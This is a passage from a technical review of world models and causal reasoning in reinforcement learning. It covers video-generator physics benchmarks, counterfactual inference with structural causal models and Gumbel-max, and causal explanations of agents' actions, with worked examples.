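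Their pouring example shows how a robot can gather that information. The robot first makes a standard trial pour of the unknown liquid. A search program then simulates the same pour with different viscosities and compares each result with the real pour on four points: how fast the receiving glass filled, how much liquid stayed behind, how much spilled and when the first liquid arrived. The robot uses the best match to work out how long to tilt the pouring glass to transfer the required amount.

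Missing information explains the other two models' failures less well. LTX-2, a video generator, received the first frame of the cup scene and a prompt saying that the ball knocks the cup over and spills the water, but the ball and cup still moved wrongly after contact and the water behaved erratically. V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that predicts how embeddings change with a robot's actions, planned pushes against the wall by looking for the action that would bring the scene closest to a goal image. When run in a physics simulator, these plans roughly resembled the intended push but didn't reliably produce the intended result. They also didn't adapt reliably when the wall was concrete. A planner can't be expected to recognise concrete that looks like any other wall before touching it, so only the push against the ordinary wall is clear evidence of a failure.

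### Telling the model what changed

*What-If World* avoids the problem of missing information by describing the change in words. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) took frames from just before an action began in recordings of driving and robot arms. For each frame, they wrote two prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car makes "a gentle, slow-speed crawl forward" or a rapid launch. Neither prompt gives the outcome. A video generator makes one video from each prompt, and a judge decides whether the two videos differ as physics predicts. The 319 pairs cover six kinds of change: surface friction, materials, obstacles, and the location, force and timing of an action.

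The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers yes-or-no questions about each pair on four points:

- Adherence: do the two videos show different actions, as the prompts asked?
- Physics: do the videos match until the change takes effect, then separate in a physically plausible way?
- Environment: is the background the same in both?
- Outcome: do the final states differ in the right direction?

The judge agreed with human labels on 82 percent of 421 samples, about as often as two people agreed with each other (84 percent). The table lists five of the nine video generators, with the percentage of pairs that passed for each. The models in the last two rows have openly available weights.

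| Model | Adherence | Physics | Environment | Outcome | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 49.2 | 42.6 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| Veo 3.1 | 48.0 | 40.1 | 70.5 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 41.7 | 28.8 | 64.9 | 32.0 | 41.8 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 25.1 | 18.8 | 73.0 | 14.7 | 32.9 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 20.4 | 12.2 | 64.9 | 10.7 | 27.0 |

Cai and colleagues use the average as their main score, but it overstates how well weak models perform. A model that ignored the change and returned the same video twice would average 25, because it would pass on environment and fail on everything else. The four open models averaged 28. The outcome score is more informative. It ranged from 11 to 17 percent for the open models and from 21 to 45 percent for the others.

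The judge also checked each video on its own, and these scores were higher. HunyuanVideo's individual videos obeyed physics 64 percent of the time, but only 12 percent of its pairs passed the physics test. Cai and colleagues conclude that models often make two convincing videos that fail to differ as they should, but their figures suggest that this is the less common problem. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every individual check, only 8 percent of pairs had the wrong outcome and 13 percent failed the physics test. These may have been the easier pairs, but most failures must have involved at least one video that was already faulty. Often the faulty video didn't show the requested action. Even Grok Imagine followed its prompt in only 69 percent of individual videos. A low score can therefore mean that a model didn't carry out the intervention, rather than that it predicted the effects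 wrongly.

Accuracy varied widely with the kind of change. Averaged over the models, the outcome was right in 40 percent of pairs that changed how hard or how far something moved, but in only 14 percent of those that changed surface friction. The lowest score, 7 percent, was for changes in an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes with conspicuous visual effects and not to hidden properties, since friction is arguably no harder to simulate than force. Subtle differences may also be harder for the judge to see. Even the best models had difficulty with timing, where the highest outcome score was 26 percent. When the prompts differed in whether a car accelerated before or after the car in front sped up, the gap between the cars often ended up almost the same.

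These models are general video generators that take text instructions, and none was trained on a particular robot's actions. The results are a reason for caution about using such generators as simulators, but they don't show how well a model like Dreamer would do.

### A walking robot on slippery ground

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested DreamerV3 in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*. A kinematic description of motion uses only positions, speeds and accelerations, while a dynamic one also includes what produces the motion, such as mass, friction and contact. They argue that world models tend to continue motion kinematically, so their predictions don't respond properly when the physical conditions change.

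Their measure, the imagined kinematic-consistency error (iKCE), compares each step of a rollout with a simple continuation of the step before:

iKCE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here T is the number of steps, x̂ₜ is the predicted state at step t, and kin is the simple continuation. In the main test, the state is the height and vertical speed of a simulated two-legged robot, and kin assumes that the speed stays constant for the next 25 milliseconds. When a foot hits the ground, the speed changes suddenly, which raises the iKCE. The test is whether the iKCE changes with friction in the rollouts as it does in the physics simulator, so a high value isn't good or bad in itself.

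The researchers varied the friction between 0.1 and 1.7 times its normal value. On the most slippery ground, the trained robot's reward fell from about 650 to about 200. Over 64 steps (1.6 seconds), a tenfold cut in friction raised the iKCE of the real motion by about two thirds. It raised the iKCE of the model's rollouts by only about 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero. Two more copies of the model, trained separately, showed no trend either. Adding noise to the robot's joint readings did change the iKCE of the model's rollouts, so the measure can detect some changes in them.

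Over 16 steps, however, the measure showed no effect of friction even in the real physics. Slipping builds up over several footfalls, and 16 steps last only 0.4 seconds. Dreamer's actor learns from rollouts about that long, so the experiment doesn't show whether those rollouts are wrong about friction.

The first test was also unfair because the model had been trained only with normal friction. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another copy with a different random friction in each episode. A tenfold cut in friction then raised the iKCE by about 30 percent in the real motion and 6 percent in the rollouts. Only the increase in the real motion was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two increases was within the noise. The fairer test therefore points in the same direction as the first but is inconclusive.

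Even this model may not have had enough information. It received only five observations before each rollout, covering an eighth of a second, which is less than one stride. If those observations don't reveal how slippery the ground is, the rollouts should not depend on it. The researchers suggest giving the model more steps first, or the friction itself as an input. The agent trained with random friction still earned a reward of about 930 across the whole range. It was trained on the model's rollouts, so they were good enough for it to learn to walk on slippery ground.

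The word "kinematic" also fits the results imperfectly. The model's rollouts departed from constant speed about 180 times as much as the real motion did over 16 steps, and about 30 times as much over 64. Each rollout began with a jump lasting one or two steps and then became smooth, without the sharp spikes that the real motion had when the feet landed, at times that shifted with friction. The missing spikes are perhaps the best evidence that the model doesn't reproduce contact with the ground, although this evidence comes from one task and one family of models.

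### Do explicitly causal models do better?

Most of the models in these tests have no explicit causal structure. Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) designed an early benchmark to test whether adding some would help, described in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*. It has two simple worlds, both seen through images. In one, heavier blocks can push lighter ones. The other is a chemical environment like Wang and colleagues', where colour changes spread along a causal graph. Researchers can make the graph larger or denser, or lengthen its causal chains.

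Ke and colleagues compared undivided networks with two kinds that represent each object separately. Graph neural networks take every pair of objects into account, while modular networks learn directed influences between objects. Modular networks performed best with more objects and longer causal chains. An undivided autoencoder also did well when an action could affect at most one other object, so the advantage of modular networks depended on how complicated the world was. Even the modular networks' score for identifying the correct state ten steps ahead fell from over 90 to about 50 when the number of blocks rose from three to five.

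In the block world, most models scored fairly well at identifying the next state, but many did only slightly better than random actions when used to move the blocks into a target arrangement, especially when there were more blocks.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* separates the effect of a causal graph from the effect of the data used to learn it. It uses three simulated tasks in which agents must coordinate, such as passing one another in a narrow corridor. Hidden intentions influence several agents' actions at once, so they can confound the recordings. To counter this, each agent takes a random action with probability σ. A method related to PCMCI then infers a causal graph from the recordings. The world model uses this graph as a mask that weights each input, while a comparison model has no mask.

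The researchers tested the models on an adversarial policy, very different from the demonstrations. Raising σ in the training data made the learned graphs more accurate and reduced the prediction error in all three tasks, in one of them by a factor of up to about 100. Better graphs therefore went with better predictions across the 1,240 trained models, but σ was a confounder that improved both. Among models trained with the same σ, the quality of the graph had no direct effect on prediction error. When the agents could observe the full state, the model without a graph did just as well.

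This fits Madapathi's point that an agent with enough data and a view of the full state can learn the effects of its actions without a graph. In Causal Dynamics Learning, Wang and colleagues found that the graph helped a lot, but their test moved irrelevant variables far outside their usual range. Here, the main change was in how the agents behaved.

The graph did help in harder conditions, where agents saw only part of the state and had learned from a limited set of positions. In a stretched version of one of the environments, the model with the graph made smaller errors, both for positions it had seen in training and for new ones. But the graph had to be correct. A model with a deliberately corrupted mask did worse than one with no mask, and the damage was greater for models trained with a high σ.

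Delays can also make the graph wrong. In one variant, a door opened three steps after an agent toggled it. A search covering fewer than three past steps found none of the mechanism, and one that went back far enough found about 60 percent of it.

Getting good data from random actions takes many more episodes as the number of agents grows. By the paper's error bound, the number of recorded episodes needed is proportional to 1/σⁿ, where n is the number of agents and σ is the probability that each one acts randomly. If each agent acts randomly 10 percent of the time, going from one agent to four multiplies the requirement by 1,000. The researchers proved the bound only for environments with finitely many states and actions, and they treat it as a rough guide elsewhere. They also advise against using such random actions outside simulation without a separate safety system.

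### The comparison that would settle it

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* proposes a more direct test, intended to check its forecast about undivided networks. The test would give an undivided network and a model with separate objects or causes the same computing budget, then test both on unfamiliar interventions, such as changes to new objects or changes with delayed effects.

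The equal training budget matters because causal models often get extra training, which can account for most of their advantage. This was the case for one of Ding and colleagues' models with the CausalVAE module.

The closest experiments each leave out part of this comparison. Ke and colleagues compared undivided and structured models, and tested some of them on unfamiliar objects, but their environments had no delayed effects. Madapathi compared one model with and without a sparse graph on a nearly equal budget, but the model received named variables and never had to find objects in an image. The multi-agent study matched the data and included a delayed effect, but it gave the causal model an extra search for the graph and tested agents on new layouts and new behaviour rather than new kinds of object.

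## Can a world model say what would have happened under another action?

A simulator can run the same moment once for each action, but a real robot can take only one. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can observe both outcomes of a single case, so anyone who asks what another action would have done has to estimate it.

### Keeping the noise and changing the action

Suppose a robot arm lifts mugs from a shelf. Grip A takes the mug from above and holds it in 60 percent of attempts. Grip B takes it by the handle and holds it in 80 percent. The robot tries grip A and drops the mug. Would grip B have held it?

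Assume first that only the wetness of the mug matters. The robot can't sense it, and it varies at random from one mug to the next. Let u be the wetness on a scale from 0 to 1 where every value is equally likely. Grip A holds if u is below 0.6, and grip B holds if u is below 0.8. With this structural causal model, one can answer the question in three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction:

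1. Infer the noise from what happened. Grip A failed, so u lies between 0.6 and 1.
2. Change the action. Grip B replaces grip A, and the rest of the model stays the same.
3. Predict with the same noise. Grip B holds if u is below 0.8, which is true for half of the remaining range, so the answer is 0.5.

An ordinary world model skips the first step. It draws a new u from the whole range, as if the robot had picked up a different mug, and outputs 0.8. That prediction is correct for the next mug but not for the one that fell, which was among the wettest 40 percent.

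For a longer episode, the model infers the noise at each step of the observed episode and reuses it at the same step of the imagined one, even after the two have diverged.

### A perfect transition model leaves the answer open

Now assume that the mugs are dry and only their position matters. Grip A can reach the left 60 percent of the shelf and grip B the right 80 percent. Each grip still succeeds as often as before, but if grip A failed, the mug must have been in the right-hand 40 percent of the shelf, where grip B always works. The probability that grip B would have succeeded is therefore 1. If the grips instead fail independently, grip A's failure gives no information about grip B, and the probability is 0.8.

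The table shows what would happen to 100 mugs under each assumption.

| Cause of failure | Both grips hold | Only A holds | Only B holds | Neither holds | Chance that B would have held, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetness | 60 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Separate faults | 48 | 12 | 32 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Position | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, grip A holds 60 mugs and grip B holds 80. A transition model with exactly the right probabilities fits all three rows, and no number of further attempts would favour one row over another. The probability that grip B would have held a mug that grip A dropped can be anything from 0.5 to 1. It can't be lower than 0.5 because at most 60 of grip B's 80 successes can be mugs that grip A also holds, so at least 20 must be among the 40 that grip A drops.

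Engineers could resolve this question by adding a sensor for wetness or position, which would make the noise part of the state. Without such a sensor, they have to assume something about the mechanism.

### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that a model's answer about what would have happened under another action can depend on the arbitrary order in which a program lists the possible outcomes. A common way to simulate a random outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each outcome, and see where a random number lands. In their example, one action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities of 25, 25, 30 and 20 percent, and another with probabilities of 0, 25, 25 and 50 percent.

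Suppose the first action led to outcome 2, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. With the segments in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number would have given outcome 3 under the second action. If the program listed outcome 4 before outcome 3, the number would have given outcome 4. Outcome 3 is an odd answer, because the second action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

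Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with an assumption they call counterfactual stability. Suppose the real action led to outcome i. Let p be the probabilities under that action and p′ those under the alternative. The outcome could have been j instead only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

In the example, this ratio is 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4. The second action could therefore have led to outcome 2 or 4, but not 3. With only two outcomes, stability means switching to the better action never turns a success into a failure. The first row of the mug table describes this case, so the answer for the mug example is 0.5.

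With more outcomes, stability alone may not give a single answer, so Oberst and Sontag propose a specific mechanism that satisfies it. Their Gumbel-max model gives each outcome j its own noise value gⱼ, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. The outcome with the highest total wins:

s′ = argmaxⱼ [ log P(j | s, a) + gⱼ ].

With Gumbel noise, each outcome is selected with exactly its probability under the transition model. To answer a counterfactual question, one draws noise values that produce the real outcome under the original action, substitutes the other action's probabilities, and checks which outcome results. In the four-outcome example, the result is still outcome 2 in 77 percent of draws and outcome 4 in the rest.

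Engineers can add the Gumbel-max mechanism to any trained model with discrete states, but data can never confirm it. If the mug fell because of where it stood, the right answer is 1, not the 0.5 that Gumbel-max gives. According to *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024), this ambiguity affects categorical counterfactuals in general.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

Oberst and Sontag used their model to examine a treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They simulated 1,000 patients with four vital signs and three possible treatments, and a nearly optimal policy chose the treatments in place of doctors. They then deleted glucose levels and diabetes status from the records, learned a transition model from the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model.

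Two standard evaluation methods scored the new policy above the doctors' policy, although the new policy was much worse. One method reweighted the recorded cases, and the other simulated new patients with the learned model. Counterfactual simulations of the recorded patients overestimated the new policy's performance just as much on average.

However, each counterfactual simulation belonged to a particular patient, so a doctor could compare it with that patient's chart. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five counterfactual simulations ended in a quick discharge. The model had no information about glucose. It had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when their other three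 vital signs are normal.

The simulated doctors could see the glucose level, so the records were confounded, like those of the driver who could see the ice. Inferring the noise doesn't correct this kind of error, because the calculation still relies on the learned transition probabilities. The glucose reading, which the model didn't have, exposed the mistake.

### Counterfactual policy search

An agent can also learn from counterfactuals. *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactually-guided policy search, which infers the noise in a recorded episode and reruns the episode in the model with a new policy. The method then uses the results to improve the policy, and periodically collects new episodes with the latest version.

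Suppose the robot's model assumes most mugs are dry, but its recordings come from a kitchen where most are wet. Fresh simulations would make grip A look too good, while reruns would use the real mugs' wetness, as far as it can be inferred from the recordings. Buesing and colleagues describe this as using logged data to remove bias from the model's predictions. They found that it improved policy evaluation and the search for better policies in a grid world, a simple environment made of squares.

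The method must be given the functions of the structural causal model, and it infers only the noise. The grid world also had deterministic transitions, as Oberst and Sontag point out, so the researchers didn't have to choose between causal models that have the same transition probabilities but imply different counterfactual outcomes.

### Look Back: learning to edit experience

In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues train a network to make counterfactual predictions directly, which they argue can be easier than ordinary prediction. Their main example is the Chrome browser's Dinosaur game, where a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. The obstacles appear at random, so an ordinary world model has to generate the next one. A counterfactual world model is given the frame with the real obstacle and only has to predict where the dinosaur would have been.

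There are two ways to build such a model. The first uses a simulator that can run two actions with the same random numbers. The network receives one complete transition and the other action, and learns to predict the other outcome. *Look Back* proves that the amount of data this takes doesn't depend on how complicated the noise is. If the learner chooses among a million candidate models and one of them is right, 10,000 pairs of transitions keep the expected error below 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary model also has to learn how often each kind of noise occurs, which can take far more data when the environment is complicated.

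The second way needs no pairs. It starts with an ordinary diffusion world model, which, like DIAMOND, turns a random image into the next frame step by step. The random image serves as the noise in a structural causal model. Given the real frame and the real action, the method runs the steps backwards to find the random image that would have produced that frame. It then runs them forwards from the same image with a different action to get the counterfactual frame. In theory this frame can be exact even if the ordinary model's probabilities for the random images are wrong, because the method takes the image from a real event.

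### Separating an action's effect from luck

*Look Back* uses these predictions to train a policy. Dreamer trains its actor by comparing each return with a baseline, which is the critic's estimate. Another standard method runs several rollouts from the same state and compares each return with the average of the others. Random events differ between rollouts, which can hide the effect of the action.

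Suppose one action is worth a point more than another, and random noise adds or subtracts 10 points. Two independent rollouts can then differ by as much as 21 points, but if they share the same noise, the difference is always 1. The new method, REINFORCE Look Back, therefore compares one real episode with counterfactual versions that have the same noise. In a one-step task where noise dominated the reward, sharing it reduced the variance of the updates from about 268,000 to 6,000. When there was almost no noise, sharing it made no difference.

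For the Dinosaur game, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 150,000 recorded decisions and turned it into a counterfactual model by the second method. They changed the game so that the agent had to jump, duck or stand still depending on the obstacle. The counterfactual model mostly kept the real obstacles. At the edge of the screen where new obstacles appear, its pixels differed from those in the real frame by an average of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 9.6 for the ordinary model.

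The next table compares policies trained with rollouts from the real game or from a learned model. The ± figures are standard deviations over 15 training runs.

| Rollouts used in training | Obstacles hit (%) | Decisions survived |
|---|---|---|
| Real game, independent luck | 7.31 ± 14.21 | 103.6 ± 29.0 |
| Real game, shared luck | 3.29 ± 0.36 | 113.9 ± 7.9 |
| Ordinary world model | 7.89 ± 14.10 | 97.5 ± 28.2 |
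| Counterfactual world model | 3.77 ± 1.15 | 109.0 ± 18.9 |

Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit about half as many obstacles on average as those trained with the ordinary one, but this difference is hard to interpret because results varied so much between runs. The ordinary model's average was 7.89 percent with a standard deviation of 14.10, which suggests that a few runs went very badly. For example, 14 runs that hit 4.3 percent of obstacles and one that hit 59 percent would give about the same figures, and a typical run would then be almost as good as one with the counterfactual model. The gap between the two models' averages is also only 1.1 times its standard error. More consistent training is the clearer benefit of the counterfactual model.

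Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method without counterfactuals, did slightly better than the counterfactual model, with 3.27 ± 0.86 percent. The counterfactual model needs less real play than methods that train in the real game, because three of the four episodes in each comparison are imagined. But it is slow, taking 75 minutes for a hundred updates, compared with 59 for the ordinary world model and 7 for the same method with a simulator.

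### Why training can use the wrong causal model

*Look Back* proves that its training updates are correct on average with exact counterfactuals from any structural causal model that has the right transition probabilities. The method therefore doesn't require knowing which structural causal model is the true one, and the paper doesn't identify it.

For example, suppose the robot tried grip A on 100 mugs, held 60 and dropped 40, and we calculate what grip B would have done with each mug. If wetness caused the drops, grip B would have held all of the 60 and half of the 40, for a total of 80. If position caused them, it would have held 40 of the 60 and all of the 40, which is also 80. The models disagree about individual mugs, but their errors cancel over the whole set, so a policy trained on any of them learns that grip B is better by 20 percentage points.

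The researchers confirmed this in RiverSwim, a small task in which an agent swims against a current. They tried four ways of linking the outcomes of the two actions, including the Gumbel-max model. All gave nearly the same average update and the same final performance. The choice of link can only affect how much the updates vary.

Sharing the noise can even make learning worse if chance determines which action is better, as in the vacuum cleaner whose current goes to one brush or the other at random. In a test with this kind of noise, sharing it made the variance of the updates 3.45 times as large as with independent rollouts and lowered the trained policy's probability of choosing the better action from 85.5 to 83.5 percent.

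### Why a single case needs the right one

The errors can't cancel when the question is about one mug. The answer to whether grip B would have saved it differs in each row of the mug table, so a causal model that was good for training could still give the wrong one. Oberst and Sontag compare such questions to medical malpractice cases, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the substandard care. Explaining to a user why a robot failed likewise requires showing that the failure would not have happened if the robot had acted differently.

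For the Dinosaur game, there is good reason to trust the individual answers. Obstacles arrive regardless of what the dinosaur does, so a counterfactual frame with the same obstacles is right in that respect. But running the diffusion steps backwards is an imperfect way to recover the noise. The recovered noise should not depend on the agent's action, yet a small network could identify the action from it 98 percent of the time. The researchers found no sign that this information affected the generated frames, and the policy updates were only slightly biased. In a game where the right answer was less obvious, it would be harder to know whether this dependence mattered.

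### Giving a range

An alternative to choosing one causal model is to report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, such as 0.5 to 1 for the mug. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) warns that such ranges are often too wide to be useful and that they widen over several steps. If an episode requires five successes in a row, each with a probability between 0.5 and 1, the probability of all five could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 1.

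Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, narrow the range by assuming stability and a second condition called counterfactual monotonicity. The second condition requires that seeing an outcome never makes it less likely under the other action. They also allow for errors in the transition probabilities, which usually come from limited data. These errors matter more than one might expect. Under stability, if grip A's success rate is a and grip B's is a higher rate b, the chance that B would have held the mug that A dropped is

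1 − (1 − b) / (1 − a).

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, this is 0.5. If each rate could be off by up to 5 percentage points, the answer could be from 0.29 to 0.67.

Calculating such ranges by brute force is impractical because each possible noise value must specify the outcome of every action in every state. Even the vacuum world, with eight states and three actions, has 8²⁴ such values, or about 5 × 10²¹. Lally and colleagues derive formulas that avoid this enumeration. They then use the ranges to look for the smallest set of action changes that would have led to a good outcome under every model they allow. In a sepsis case, changing one dose might have saved the patient under the best estimate of the transition probabilities, but not under another estimate that fits the data. Their method would not count that change as sufficient.

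The ranges are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Both assumptions rule out the shelf on which grip B succeeds wherever grip A fails, even though such a shelf is physically plausible.

### WhatIf: choosing a robot's plan by its risk of harm

As with the two brushes, the average gain from switching grips doesn't determine how often a switch does harm. Switching from grip A to grip B turns a success into a failure for none of the mugs in the first row of the table, 12 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. A planner that allowed at most a 10 percent risk of harm would switch only in the first case.

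In *WhatIf*, Yang and colleagues propose a planner of this kind for robot arms. Its world model infers the physical situation from the robot's observations, including lasting properties, such as an object's mass and friction, and the noise in a single step. The model then builds a causal graph for each possible action. If the gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, the graph has arrows from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue block. If the gripper grasps the red block instead, the second arrow may disappear, but the model keeps the masses it has already inferred.

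The model predicts a counterfactual outcome by adding the difference between its predictions for the two actions to the observed outcome. Any object that neither action affects therefore keeps its real position, and errors common to both predictions cancel.

The planner compares a new plan with its current one in the same set of sampled situations. It switches only if the new plan is better on average and the estimated risk of harm is below a limit. Sharing the situations also reduces the number of rollouts needed, to a tenth if the two plans' returns have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. After a failure, the planner searches for the plan that would have worked best in the situation it inferred. If no plan would have done better, the choice of action didn't cause the failure. For the next attempt, the planner keeps its estimates of mass and friction but draws new momentary noise.

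The robot can check its estimates of mass and friction by pushing the object again, but it can't replay the momentary noise. Yang and colleagues try to constrain the model's estimate of that noise with a round-trip test during training. The model predicts the outcome of another action, infers the situation from this imagined outcome, and must then recover the real outcome under the real action. This catches some inconsistent models. But the two models in their proof, one with outcomes U and U and the other with U and −U, would both pass, so the test can't show which is right. Training on pairs of outcomes from a simulator could distinguish them.

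*WhatIf* proposes experiments but reports no results. The researchers intend to copy a simulated scene and run different actions in the copies with the same random numbers. They would compare the outcomes with the model's counterfactual predictions and measure how often changing the plan actually did harm. For failed attempts, they would check whether the plan that the model recommended afterwards would have succeeded under the same random numbers. In one test, they would give the data-collecting policy information that the model lacks, to see how hidden confounding affects the results.

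Even good results would show only that the model had learned the simulator's way of using random numbers. Another simulator with the same transition probabilities could use the random numbers differently and give different answers, as in Oberst and Sontag's example with the reordered outcomes. This is less of a problem if the random numbers stand for physical quantities such as friction or an object's exact position, because the laws of mechanics then determine what each action would have done.

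## Can a world model explain why an agent acted as it did?

Suppose the textbook vacuum cleaner, whose suction never fails, moves right from cell 1, which is clean, to cell 2, which is dirty. Its owner asks why. The owner could be asking any of three questions.

| Question | Answer | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| What does the action lead to? | The robot reaches cell 2 and cleans it. | A model of the environment, and the policy for anything after the first step |
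| What would have followed from another action? | If it had sucked first, cell 2 would have stayed dirty for one step longer. | The same, with a different first action |
| What would have had to differ for the robot to choose otherwise? | If cell 1 had been dirty, it would have sucked. | The policy, and a model of the environment to show which differences are possible |

The first two answers depend on the policy because the robot cleans cell 2 only if it chooses to suck when it gets there. If chance affected the outcome, the second answer would also depend on the noise in that particular case, and *Counterfactual World Models* proves that a model trained on ordinary transitions can't answer that question by itself. The third question is about the robot's choice, so anyone with access to the policy can check an answer by running the policy on the altered state and seeing which action it outputs.

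Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) report in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that most methods that contrast two actions compare their outcomes. A rejected loan applicant would want to know something else, which is what to change to get a different decision. Gajcin and Dusparic add that an agent's reasons may lie outside the current state. In their example, an agent crosses ice despite the risk of a large penalty because it values speed over safety. An explanation that mentioned only the positions of the agent and the ice would omit this preference.

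### A causal graph drawn by hand

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explained agents that had no world model. It introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which each arrow is tied to an action. In StarCraft II, for example, supply depots and barracks affect the size of the agent's army only when the agent trains new units. The researchers drew the graph by hand, with nine variables and four actions, and fitted its equations to the agent's experience during training.

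The method explains an action by following the arrows in its graph from the action to the reward and reporting the first and last links. For example, its explanation for why the agent didn't build barracks is that a supply depot was more desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. But barracks also lead to that goal in the same graph, so this doesn't explain why a depot was the better choice at that moment.

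Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing and then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know". Those given causal explanations averaged 10.9 points out of 16, compared with 9.0 for those told only which variables each action would probably increase, and 8.5 for those given no explanations. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to trust, though they remark that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player.

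### Learning the graph and tracing chains to reward

In their 2023 paper on explanation, Yu and colleagues learned the causal graph from data and built it into a world model that can also train the agent. They used conditional independence tests to find the graph's arrows, as in Causal Dynamics Learning, and gave each next-step variable a network that takes only that variable's causes as input.

Learning a separate graph for each action would take a lot of data. Yu and colleagues therefore learn one graph for all actions and use attention to estimate which arrows matter under each. To predict a given variable, the network converts the action into a list of numbers q. Each state variable i has its own learned list kᵢ. The weight of variable i is

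αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₗ exp(kₗ · q)),

where the sum covers all the state variables that are causes in the graph. The action itself gets the remaining weight. The network multiplies each input's contribution by its weight, adds the results and makes its prediction from the total.

In the vacuum world, the next state of cell 1 depends on its current state and, when the robot sucks, on the robot's position. Under Left, the network might learn scores kᵢ · q of 2 for the cell's current state and −2 for position. The weights would then be 0.87 for the current state, 0.02 for position and 0.12 for the action. With a threshold of 0.1, the graph for Left would have no arrow from position to cell 1.

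This is only an approximate guide to influence. A small weight can multiply a large contribution. The weights also depend on the action but not on the state, so the graph for Suck is the same whichever cell the robot is in, even though sucking in cell 1 can't clean cell 2.

To explain an action, the method runs the world model and the policy forward for several steps, taking the most likely outcome at each one. It links the variables at each step with the arrows for the action taken at that step. The causal chain consists of the paths that lead from the current state, through variables the explained action influences, to the rewards the user asks about.

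One chain comes from a StarCraft task in which the agent earns a point for each new marine. The agent builds supply depots, which increase from 7 to 11. Barracks then increase from 1 to 6, and after four steps marines have increased from 0 to 6. Yu and colleagues say the agent builds depots so that it is allowed to build barracks and can supply the marines. The game requires a depot before any barracks, but this agent already had seven depots and a barracks. The chain shows that depots can affect the reward, but not how many of the six marines depended on the new depots. Finding that out would require simulating a different first action and comparing the results, which the method also allows.

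The researchers tested the action-specific graphs in an artificial environment with five state variables, four actions and misleading correlations, such as two unrelated variables that both grow over time. Accuracy in recovering the true dependencies was 99.3 percent for the full method, 97.0 percent for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0 percent for attention alone. According to the environment's equations, 26 of the 100 possible arrows are real. If the score counts present and absent arrows equally, a method that drew no arrows would get 74 percent, the full method made less than one error on average, and attention alone made about ten.

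Such errors can distort an explanation. In the StarCraft task, attention without the learned graph gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots, because the agent always builds more depots as the game goes on.

In StarCraft, a pole-balancing task and two versions of a spacecraft-landing task, policies trained on the causal model, which uses a sparse graph, earned returns close to those of policies trained on dense models.

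### A missing arrow

In StarCraft, workers collect minerals, so more workers bring in more money, but the learned graph has no arrow from workers to money. Yu and colleagues attribute this to poor exploration, because the agent didn't try building extra workers often enough for the data to reveal the effect. The missing arrow therefore reflects the agent's limited experience and isn't evidence that workers have no effect on money in the game.

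The model's error may even help to explain the agent correctly. The policy trained on rollouts from this model, in which extra workers would not have brought in extra money. If the agent neglected workers, the right explanation could be that the model predicted no benefit from them, although this would mislead someone who wanted to learn how to play.

The same reasoning doesn't work for the spacecraft, where Yu and colleagues fitted the explanatory model to 150,000 samples from an already trained policy. The graph showed no causes for the spacecraft coming to rest, and they concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the policy. But the missing arrows show only that these flights contained too little evidence about what brings the craft to rest. A reward for resting could still have shaped the policy during its training.

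### Generating the state in which the agent would have acted differently

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tried to answer the third question with pictures. They added a reverse world model to DreamerV3. The reverse model learns from the same recordings played backwards, and predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it. The user names the action they wanted the agent to take, the ordinary world model predicts the resulting state, and the reverse model generates an earlier state from which the agent could have reached it.

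By Bayes' rule, a reverse model that fits its training data perfectly satisfies

P(s | s′, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) P(s),

where P(s) is how often the agent was in state s during training and π(a | s) is how often it then took action a. The policy enters through π, which is why the generated state can say something about the agent's choices. But the formula favours states that were common in training, and π averages over all the policies the agent had along the way. The final policy might not choose the wanted action in the generated state, and Singh and colleagues report no test of whether it does.

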